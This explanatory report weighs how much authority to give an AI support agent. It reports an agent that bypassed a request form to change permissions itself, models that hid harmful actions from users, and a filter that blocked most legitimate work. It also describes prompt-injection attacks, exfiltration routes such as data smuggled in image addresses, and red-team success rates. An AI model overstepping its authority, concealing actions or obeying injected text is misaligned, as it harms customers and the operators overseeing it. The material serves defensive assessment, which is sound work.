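# Deciding how much access to give an AI system: evidence and criteria before wider deployment

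## What is being decided when an AI system gets more access

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, as well as producing text. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot can explain an invoice, but an agent can also open it, look up the supplier and send the money. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases, code and payment systems, and someone in each company has to decide how much the agent may do there and how often a person must approve its actions first. A security assessment provides evidence for that decision.

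The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. Each part adds something for an attacker to exploit. A web search tool brings strangers' text into the system, and an email tool can send the system's mistakes to people outside it.

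OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, compares three ways of handling the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor record, and asks someone about any detail that looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the invoice doesn't fit them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

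Suppose the agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse. The employee would recognise renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone more senior, while the software would stop. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task, and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, every component will let the payment through. But renewing means signing a contract with legal consequences, which nobody authorised the agent to do.

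### Capability, access, authority and autonomy

Four different things are at work in the invoice case, and people often run them together.

Capability is what the system can do when it has the means. Access is the data, systems and tools it can technically reach. Authority is what the organisation permits it to do, for whom and within what limits. Autonomy is how far it may use that authority without a person deciding each step. The invoice agent had the capability to renew the subscription and the access to pay for it, but no authority to do so. Because of its autonomy, no person checked its inference before it made the payment.

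These can vary separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, contrasts an agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day with no supervision, with an agent that has many tools and keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent has little reach and a lot of autonomy; the well-equipped one has the reverse. The essay grades autonomy by the role left to the user:

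- an operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request;
- a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent;
- a consultant gives feedback while the agent leads;
- an approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or a consequential action needs a signature;
- an observer can read the logs and press an off-switch.

The essay's main claim is that developers choose the level. A better model does not oblige anyone to remove an approval step.

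An AI system's ability and its access are not fully separate. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, notes that what practitioners call an agent's ability depends partly on its tools, memory and permissions, so the bare model is only part of what an assessor has to examine. The survey also distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. For example, clicking a button is trivial for the model, but if the button confirms a deletion in an administrator's session, the click carries the administrator's rights.

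The usual rule for granting access is least privilege, which means a program or person gets only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. The Australian guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user making the request. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, traces such overpowered systems to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

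An earlier edition of the entry, OWASP's *LLM08*, describes an assistant that summarises a user's mail. An attacker sends a message whose wording leads the model to send spam from the user's mailbox. The company could install a mail tool that can only read messages, keep the current tool but give it read-only permission, or change neither and have the user review and send every draft. Limiting how many messages go out per hour would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

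### Why a valid credential does not settle what an agent may do

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds workplace assistants, describes a test of an agent whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. No attacker was involved, and nobody had told the agent to do this. This is one anecdote from a developer's own testing and doesn't show how often such things happen, but the mechanism is clear. The tester's sign-in established who was asking and her message established what she wanted, but neither established what the agent was allowed to do on her behalf.

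Vuppala recommends delegating a task, never a role. The agent receives temporary permission to submit one request for one kind of access to one dashboard. If it tries to grant the access itself, the application blocks the attempt, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning led to it. The standards for this are still immature. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from NIST, the United States standards institute, is a concept paper and leaves the full risk assessment to the organisation.

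The underlying weakness is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, which turned source code into something a machine could run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

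Every check passed. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler held some authority from the user and some from the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program is led to use its rights for the wrong party. Hardy's fix was to replace general permission with a token that names one file and carries the right to write to it. Vuppala proposes something similar for dashboards.

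Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. Programmers can force a database to treat a stranger's input as data and never as a command. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the company's instructions and the candidate's CV.

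David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate this flaw. Training a model to favour its owner's instructions, or labelling outside text as such, lowers the odds of a successful attack. He puts more weight on ordinary, non-AI limits on what the system can do, and endorses the rule that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers should have no tool that the company would refuse to give a stranger. He adds that a language model may be the wrong choice where a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His argument is based on how the models work, so testing is still needed to find out how often an attack would succeed against a particular agent.

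### The support agent

A hypothetical company has an AI support agent that reads customers' emails and records and drafts replies, and a person sends each reply. The support team asks to let the agent send replies itself and issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. The team expects about 1,000 refunds a day. If every refund reached the limit, the company would pay out about $200,000 a day without a person looking at any of the payments.

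| | Today | Under the request |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Reads a complaint, finds the record, writes a reply | No change in the model |
| Access | Customers' emails and records | Adds the means to send replies and to pay refunds |
| Authority | Draft replies for staff | Send replies; refund up to $200 |
| Autonomy | A person decides whether each reply goes out | No person decides on a reply, or on a refund within the limit |

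The present arrangement already carries some risk. In discussing a nearly identical agent, OpenAI observes that approval before sending does not address the sensitive records the agent has already read, or other permitted ways for the data to get out. The request would remove the human approval that OWASP recommended for its mailbox assistant.

The request fails David C's rule as it stands, because anyone in the world can email a support desk and few companies would let anyone in the world issue refunds. OpenAI's checklist asks for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers, and the team wants to remove the person from two of those checks. The team could fairly point out that the payment system would enforce the $200 limit by itself, and that OpenAI counts enforced payment thresholds as a control. But the limit restricts the size of a refund, not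 whether the company owes it, so a $180 payment to someone who never bought anything would pass.

The Australian guidance is stricter still and recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that might rule out even the drafting, because the agent handles customers' records. OpenAI sells the technology, so it has an interest in companies adopting it, while the security agencies lose nothing when a company does without it. A company has to choose its own position between the two, and it needs facts about its own agent to do so.

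### More authority, or the same authority in more places

The refund request would give one agent more authority. If the company instead moved the drafting agent, unchanged, to a second brand with different customers and staff, that would also be an expansion, but it would be easier to miss because no permissions change.

Giving an AI agent more authority increases the maximum harm it can do in a single run. Deploying it more widely with the same authority increases the number of runs and changes who can write to it, whose data it holds and who checks its work. Evidence gathered at one brand with careful reviewers may not apply at another where reviewers are hurried. To account for such differences, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates that would approve an agent for one technical specification and one operating environment. Adding a new database tool or moving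 the agent to a different workplace application would end the approval.

The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits its privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The review at launch could not have covered the other agents' reliance, which developed later.

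For either kind of expansion, the company has five options. It can expand access as the team asked. It can expand access with conditions, for instance by letting the agent send replies about delivery dates while a person still approves refunds, or by allowing small refunds for a month under a daily total. It can hold access at its present level while it gathers evidence. It can narrow access, for instance if the assessment shows that the agent can open every customer's record when it needs only the record of the person writing. Or it can withdraw the agent altogether. A named person has to sign for the decision. A team that asks for more access should expect that it may end up with less than it has now, and different parts of a request can get different decisions.

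### What the assessment has to find out

An assessment produces findings of three kinds: attack paths, capabilities and the state of the controls.

An attack path is a chain of steps from something an attacker can influence to a harmful effect. Here, it would be any steps that let an outsider use an email to get a wrongful refund or another customer's address. Findings about capability instead describe what the agent can do with its tools, including things nobody intended. An agent that skips its assigned procedure and tries a more direct route, as Vuppala's did, needs firmer limits than one that follows the procedure, even if both have the same access.

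Controls are the measures that prevent, limit, detect or reverse a harmful action. Whether they work when something goes wrong determines the effective blast radius, OpenAI's term for the harm still possible once the enforced controls are counted. Suppose the company writes the $200 limit into the agent's instructions but not into the payment system. The limit looks the same in a policy document either way, but a malicious email might get the model to disregard an instruction, whereas a limit in the payment system would hold whatever the model had read.

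## What analysis of access and attack paths can show

Before anyone tries to attack the support agent, an assessor can usually use its permission settings, tool lists, connection diagrams and supplier contracts to work out what it could do if its model went completely wrong. Much of the risk is visible at this stage because it comes from the agent's design. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists memory, tool permissions and how agents delegate to one another as design choices that can limit or amplify a weakness.

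### From an outsider's email to a refund

The analysis starts with a list of the agent's accounts and their credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Russel Van Tuyl (2026) tells security teams to record which non-human accounts exist, what created them, what they connect to and what they can reach. Van Tuyl runs services at SpecterOps, a vendor that clients hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses. The support agent has an account for the mailbox, another for the customer database and a key for the model provider's service. The request would add permission to send from the support address and a credential for the payment system.

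Attackers can steal and use an AI system's credentials without manipulating the model. Van Tuyl cites the attack on Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot. The attackers broke into one environment, stole access tokens there and used them to reach other systems and sensitive data. So for each credential on the list, the assessor also asks what a thief could do with it.

The next step is to find out what each account can do. The agent's database account may be able to open every customer's record, because that was the quickest way to set it up, even though the support team would probably say the agent reads only the record of whoever wrote in. Staff send the replies today, but some mail services bundle permission to save drafts with permission to send. If this one does, the agent could already send replies, and only its instructions would be stopping it. Van Tuyl thinks most teams underestimate how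 much access these systems accumulate. He sells the remedy and gives no figures, but an administrator can easily check an account by exporting its permissions and comparing them with the agent's job. The comparison can go out of date because, as OpenAI warns, an update can give a read-only connector the power to write.

Then the assessor marks every input that an outsider can influence. These include the email and its attachments and, less obviously, the parts of the customer database that customers typed, such as their names, delivery instructions and reasons for returns. An attacker could leave instructions for the agent in a delivery note weeks before the agent reads it. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, harmful text from one customer's case could also affect how it handles another's.

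From each marked input, the assessor follows the chain forward to an effect that matters, such as a payment or a disclosure, and looks for an independent boundary on the way, meaning a check that holds even if the model does exactly what the attacker wants. A limit inside the payment system qualifies, unlike a sentence in the agent's instructions. A second model that reviews the first one's actions is a doubtful case. OpenAI classes such a reviewer as advisory and would never rely on it alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, which sells tools for building agents, similarly recommends fixed controls outside the agent that govern every exchange between it and the outside world.

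In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The code repository contains an attacker's instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent has permission to propose a fix but not to merge it into the product. The attacker may still waste the agent's time or get it to propose something harmful, but the attempt stops before it reaches customers.

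The same exercise for the support agent gives this map:

| What the outsider does | Harmful effect | What stops it today | What stops it under the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails text telling the agent to put another customer's address in its reply | A stranger gets personal data | The employee who reads the draft | Nothing, if the database account can open every record |
| Claims a refund for an order that never existed | Wrongful payment | The agent cannot pay | The $200 limit caps the amount; nothing checks the order |
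| Repeats the claim from many addresses | Many wrongful payments | The agent cannot pay | Nothing, unless the payment system enforces a daily total |
| Hides instructions in a delivery note | A disclosure or payment in a later case | The employee, and the agent's inability to pay | Only the $200 limit |
| Steals the database credential | Bulk copying of customer records | Only the database's own limits | Only the database's own limits |

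Ordinary software can close several of these gaps. The database can limit the agent to the record of the customer whose message it is handling, provided the company identifies customers by something harder to forge than the sender's address. The payment system can require a matching paid order for every refund, cap the refund at what the order cost, and send the money only to the card used for the order. Someone who never bought anything then could not get any money, whatever they persuaded the model to do. A customer who falsely reports a missing parcel could still get up to $200, but such a customer can fool a human clerk too.

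### Three measures of reach and harm

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. An agent's reachable surface is everything open to it: data, systems, actions and outside destinations. The effective blast radius, again, is the harm that enforced controls leave possible. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before a person or system independent of it has to decide again. Applied to the support agent, with the request exactly as the team made it, they come out as follows:

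| | Today | Under the request |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The support mailbox, every record the database account can open, the queue of drafts | The same, plus any email address and the refund function |
| Effective blast radius | Misuse of records the agent has read; bad drafts that a reviewer misses | Disclosure of any reachable record to anyone; wrongful refunds of up to $200 each, without a limit on their number |
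| Maximum completed effect | A misleading draft in the queue, if nothing else can carry data out | Customer data in a stranger's inbox, or a long run of payments |

The team forecasts 1,000 refunds a day, but nothing limits an attacker to that number. If the payment system accepts ten refunds a minute, someone in full control of the agent could trigger 14,400 a day, worth $2.88 million at $200 each. A cap on the total amount refunded each day would reduce that loss sharply, but the company would have to set it above legitimate demand. If legitimate refunds average $40, 1,000 of them come to $40,000, so the worst-case loss would still be tens of thousands of dollars a day. Requiring each refund to match an order would probably protect more of the money than the daily cap.

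Neither control reduces the risk from the emails. The company may recover part of a wrongful payment, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. Because that harm is irreversible, permission to send emails is arguably more dangerous than permission to issue refunds, although only the refunds have a dollar amount attached.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

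Each of an AI agent's permissions can look reasonable to the team that grants it. For example, the mail administrators let it read email, the database team lets it look up customers, and the support manager lets it reply, but none of them has approved the combination. OpenAI therefore wants companies to review capabilities both individually and together, since an agent that can access sensitive data and send messages could disclose that data.

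The best-known statement of the problem comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to content that an attacker can control;
- a way to communicate outside that could carry the data away.

The theft works by prompt injection. Willison imagines an email telling an assistant that its owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three features is missing, because the assistant must have access to private data, read the attacker's text and be able to send the data out.

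A single tool can also combine these features. Willison describes an attack on a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could open private code, publish proposed changes and read public bug reports, which anyone may file. An attacker could therefore file a bug report instructing the AI system to copy private code into a public proposal. Willison lists more than a dozen other products in which researchers found attacks of this type, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The list shows that the weakness recurs in products from large companies, but not how often criminals exploit it. The vendors fixed almost all the cases promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can't do that for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers.

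Routes by which data can leave a system are easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show a link for someone to click. Even with the present support agent, an attacker's email could tell it to put an image in its draft, with the customer's details written into the image's web address. If the reviewer's screen loads images automatically, it will send those details to the attacker's server when it requests the image, before the employee has decided anything. The table's entry for today's maximum completed effect is therefore correct only if the review screen blocks remote images, which an assessor can check in minutes.

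Some vendors sell filters meant to recognise malicious instructions. Willison distrusts them because a filter that catches 95% of attacks still lets a determined attacker keep trying. Adversarial tests are needed to measure how often attacks get through in practice, but the combination argument depends only on the premise that some can get through.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's observation into a design rule. It names three properties:

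- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that persists, such as a file or an account balance. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable means of validation.

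Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical assistant that manages a mailbox, and the same options apply to the support desk. Dropping A would mean reading mail only from trusted senders, which a support desk cannot do. Without B, the agent could explain the returns policy but could not look up an order. Restricting C by having a person approve each message is roughly the current arrangement. The requested change would give the agent all three properties and remove that approval, which breaks the rule.

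An agent may also switch properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The support company could adapt this by having its agent read the email and fill in a form with an order number and a complaint type from a fixed list. Ordinary software would then use the form to decide the refund. The form would have to exclude free text, because it would carry the attacker's instructions into the next step.

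Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers harmful changes, while his own test covers only data theft. He soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the pairing of A and C as safe, although an agent with those two properties can do damage without seeing any private data. A member of the Meta team replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as those inside a sealed test environment. The team also changed the diagram's wording to "lower risk" and described the rule as a minimum.

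The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on what "sensitive" means. An agent might read strangers' emails and issue refunds without ever seeing a customer record. Someone who takes B to mean private data would count two properties and let the agent run unsupervised. On Meta's interpretation, the payment system is itself sensitive, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. The rule works only if the company has already classified its systems correctly.

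Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but objects that human confirmation shifts the burden to the user, which the company considers a known way to fail. Meta concedes that users may confirm warnings blindly. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background, and is researching whether oversight agents could approve actions instead. Under OpenAI's standard, an oversight agent would be an advisory check and could not be the last barrier before a payment.

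Meta says explicitly that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The workplace agent that skipped its request form because of a deadline had B and C, which the rule allows together, and no attacker was involved. If a request breaks the rule, that is a good reason to hold it back or redesign it, but an agent can satisfy the rule and still have far more power than its job requires.

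### Limits for each kind of action

The combination rules give one answer for a whole agent, but a company may want to let the same agent do some things alone and others only with approval. The Security Autonomy Matrix, which Lenny Zeltser outlines for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, has a row for each workflow and a separate decision for each of five classes of action: read, write, send, spend and delete. Zeltser separates the classes because mistakes in each have different consequences. For example, a wrong read changes nothing but may expose data, while a wrongly sent message can't be unsent.

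Each class gets one of five levels of autonomy:

- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends, and a person acts.
- Supervised: the AI acts after a person approves each action.
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone, and a person audits afterwards.

The support agent is now at Advisory for sending and Manual for spending. The team's request would move sending to Independent, assuming somebody audits the replies, and spending to Conditional. Both changes would skip Supervised, the level at which the agent prepares the reply or refund and an employee approves it. Zeltser considers the move from Supervised to Conditional the largest jump in authority, because from Conditional onward the AI can act without a person approving each action. Supervised is therefore a middle option in the matrix that the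 team hasn't requested.

Changing an action so that it can be undone may also let an agent take it without approval. Zeltser wants a person to approve any action whose damage could spread before the company can undo it. In his example, an agent removes fraudulent messages from employees' mailboxes. If it moves them to a recoverable quarantine, an administrator can restore any removed by mistake, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. The support company could similarly hold each refund for a day in a queue where staff can cancel it. Holding outgoing emails would help only if somebody checked them during the delay.

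Setting levels class by class can miss risks that come from combining permissions. A company could reasonably let one agent read on its own and another send on its own, but a single agent allowed to do both can disclose whatever it reads. Someone has to check the whole row against Willison's three features before signing it.

AWS sorts agents more coarsely. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four scopes, illustrated with an agent that books meetings:

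- In Scope 1 the agent finds free times, and a person makes the booking.
- In Scope 2 it makes the booking after a person approves.
- In Scope 3 a person asks for a meeting, and the agent books it without further approval.
- In Scope 4 the agent notices from a meeting summary that people agreed to meet again, and books the session without anyone asking.

AWS distinguishes "agency", the actions a system is permitted and enabled to take, from autonomy, how freely the system acts within those limits. It notes that an agent can have much of one and little of the other, but the matrix has no obvious place for such an agent because the two rise together, from none through limited and high to full.

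Huang (2025) makes this his main objection in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance. An agent that can only read but searches company data all day without supervision poses different risks from one that can change records but needs approval for each change. He also rejects the label "no agency" for Scope 1, since a read-only agent still chooses what to search for and how to combine it, and could gather personal information that nobody meant it to see. The support agent illustrates his argument because it cannot send or change anything, which puts it in Scope 1, but an incoming email starts it without an employee's request, which is a feature of Scope 4.

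Huang's alternative is a nine-cell grid that classifies an agent by its access (read, write or both) and its autonomy (low, medium or high), so a company can increase one without the other. His example of a read-only agent with high autonomy is a fraud detector that examines millions of transactions a day and flags suspicious ones for people to review. He scores access and autonomy from 1 to 3 each and multiplies the scores. The fraud detector gets 3, as would the current support agent, which also reads freely and leaves actions to people. If the request were granted, the support agent would get 9, the maximum.

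The grid is clearer than AWS's single scale, but the score leaves out most of what the attack-path map contains. An agent with a $200 refund limit and one with a $2 million limit would both get 9, and the score doesn't depend on whether strangers can write to the agent. The score may help a company decide which of fifty agents to examine first, but it adds little to the map when the company is deciding about one agent.

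### What a worst case on paper is worth

None of this work requires an estimate of how likely an attack is. The assessor assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent does and works out what the enforced boundaries still allow. If the company cannot accept the disclosure of customers' data, and no boundary prevents it, the company can refuse that part of the request at once, whether an attack would succeed one time in ten or one time in ten thousand. The same reasoning can also support approval, because how easily the agent can be tricked matters much less if the worst outcome is a loss the company would tolerate.

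Analysis of access and attack paths cannot distinguish a model that resists nearly every attack from one that fails at the first. Most useful agents could do serious harm in the worst case, and so could an employee with access to the payment system. A company that decided on worst cases alone would refuse to give agents a lot of work that it already trusts people to do.

The worst case can also be wrong if the inventory is incomplete, because the map leaves out paths through any account that nobody listed. OpenAI notes that when a supplier runs the agent's platform, the customer may be unable to see some of the infrastructure and then has to ask what evidence the supplier can provide. Agents that can run any code are harder still to map, because nobody can list everything they might do. Van Tuyl warns that a team that allows arbitrary actions creates attack paths it may not fully understand.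 He cites the case of Cline, an AI coding assistant, in which planted instructions combined with weaknesses in the software supply chain. The method suits the support agent better because its tools do a few specific things.

Even a complete map only describes the system as designed. The payment software might have an unknown flaw that lets two partial refunds on one order each reach $200, or the reviewer who currently serves as the boundary might approve drafts without reading them. In both cases the analyst would wrongly mark the path as closed. The $200 limit itself is documented but unconfirmed until someone submits a $201 refund and sees the payment system refuse it.

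## What adversarial tests can show

The map of attack paths assumes that an attacker can make the model do anything. Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, measures how often attacks succeed in practice. Testers attack the agent as an outsider would and record the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### How testers build a prompt-injection test

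AgentDojo, a free test environment that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, illustrates the basic design. It simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack, with imitation tools for each. Every test case combines an ordinary task from a user with a harmful task from an attacker. While working on the user's task, the agent reads something, such as an email, that contains the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

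The support company could build similar tests from its own map. The ordinary task might be to answer an emailed complaint about a late parcel. Testers would put an instruction in the email or in an old delivery note. They would decide beforehand what counts as harm, such as a reply containing another customer's address or a refund without a matching order. Software can then check the outgoing mail and the payment log for these harms.

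The testers should also record whether the agent answered the complaint, because an agent that refuses all work would get a perfect security score. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags as an attack. In one test it blocked slightly more attacks than a rival defence, but the agent it protected completed only 16% of its users' tasks.

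One run per test case isn't enough, because a language model's output is partly random and an attack email that fails once may work on a later try. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), by staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes attempts to make an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five harmful tasks. With one try at each task, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and with 25 tries the average rose to 80%. Anyone can send a support desk 25 emails, so the higher figure is more realistic for an agent like the company's.

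The average also hides large differences between the tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom for them. Running a malicious program often worked. Stealing the files worked much less often, but it would do far more damage than the email. CAISI therefore recommends examining each task's rate separately. The support company would likewise want separate rates for disclosed addresses and wrongful refunds.

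### Attacks made for the target

The choice of attacks can affect a test's result more than the choice of model. When CAISI used the attacks that came with AgentDojo, the best of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against this model, practicing on some of the office tasks and testing on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agent's setting.

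Public competitions bring in far more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, including customer support. More than 60,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent read.

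These percentages depend on what the organisers count. Dividing the successes by the attempts gives about 3.4%, but the paper's overall rate is 12.7% because its denominator is user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. A buyer who compares two suppliers' rates without checking that they use the same denominator could pick the weaker product.

The organisers also collected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single try got the agent to break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten tries, most models had failed in nearly all the scenarios.

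Defences have fared badly against attackers who study them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get harmful content out of a model. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how the defence responds, revises the attack and tries again. They gave these attacks plenty of computing power, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

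Two of the defences emphasise the user's request so that the model gives less weight to text from third parties. Standard attacks beat them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with standard attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also got past three of four filters that look for malicious text more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers, but they found that combining several didn't solve the problem.

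Automated attacks also miss things. On a selected set of scenarios, the researchers' search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove a defence robust, since a test can at most fail to break it. But a single success proves that an attack is possible. If testers get the support agent to send them a stranger's address even once, the company knows that this can happen, however many earlier attempts failed.

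Suppliers sometimes advertise that their agent has withstood thousands of attacks, but many of those may be the same trick in different words. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model separately on successful attacks from two automated attackers, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. They then tested each version with new attacks on 40 known weak spots. At worst, the attacks succeeded in 19 cases against the version trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other. The test was small and deliberately hard, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. The researchers partly attribute it to attackers that find one trick and keep repeating it. A buyer should ask how many different techniques a supplier tried.

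### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

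The rates are too low in one respect, though, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. For the refund request, 16% would be the relevant figure, because the money would be gone whether or not the agent mentioned it.

The organisers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the competition, between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company will therefore learn very little from testing a strong model with attacks that worked on weak ones.

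Newer models do considerably better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model in July 2026, includes a test with 1,130 attacks from another Gray Swan contest. Without added safeguards, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model. It was 43.9% for Luna, a less capable model in the same family, so a company that switches to a smaller model to save money can more than double its risk of a successful attack.

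Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refined their attacks, with and without added safeguards. In coding and screen control, the safeguards were probes that check incoming material for injected instructions. In the browser, Anthropic used its "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second model that blocks dangerous actions. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, the results were:

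| What the agent does | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code | 200 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Operates a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Uses a web browser | 10 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The developer tested its own product, and its finding that no attack succeeded covers only the attacks it tried. Even if future attacks were exactly like those, zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true attack success rate as high as about 2.3%, the 95% upper confidence limit.

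Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of auto mode in Claude Code, its programming agent. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically for auto mode, and it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time. His sample was small and Heaton's account is second-hand, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Heaton argues that such scores support a much narrower claim than buyers assume, though he doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty.

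Independent test results are becoming easier to find. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a failure rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks on Gray Swan's new public tracker, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can download and run themselves, failed 94.3% of the time. iAfrica doesn't report which added safeguards were active. PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have broken leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a 2.5% failure rate on the tracker.

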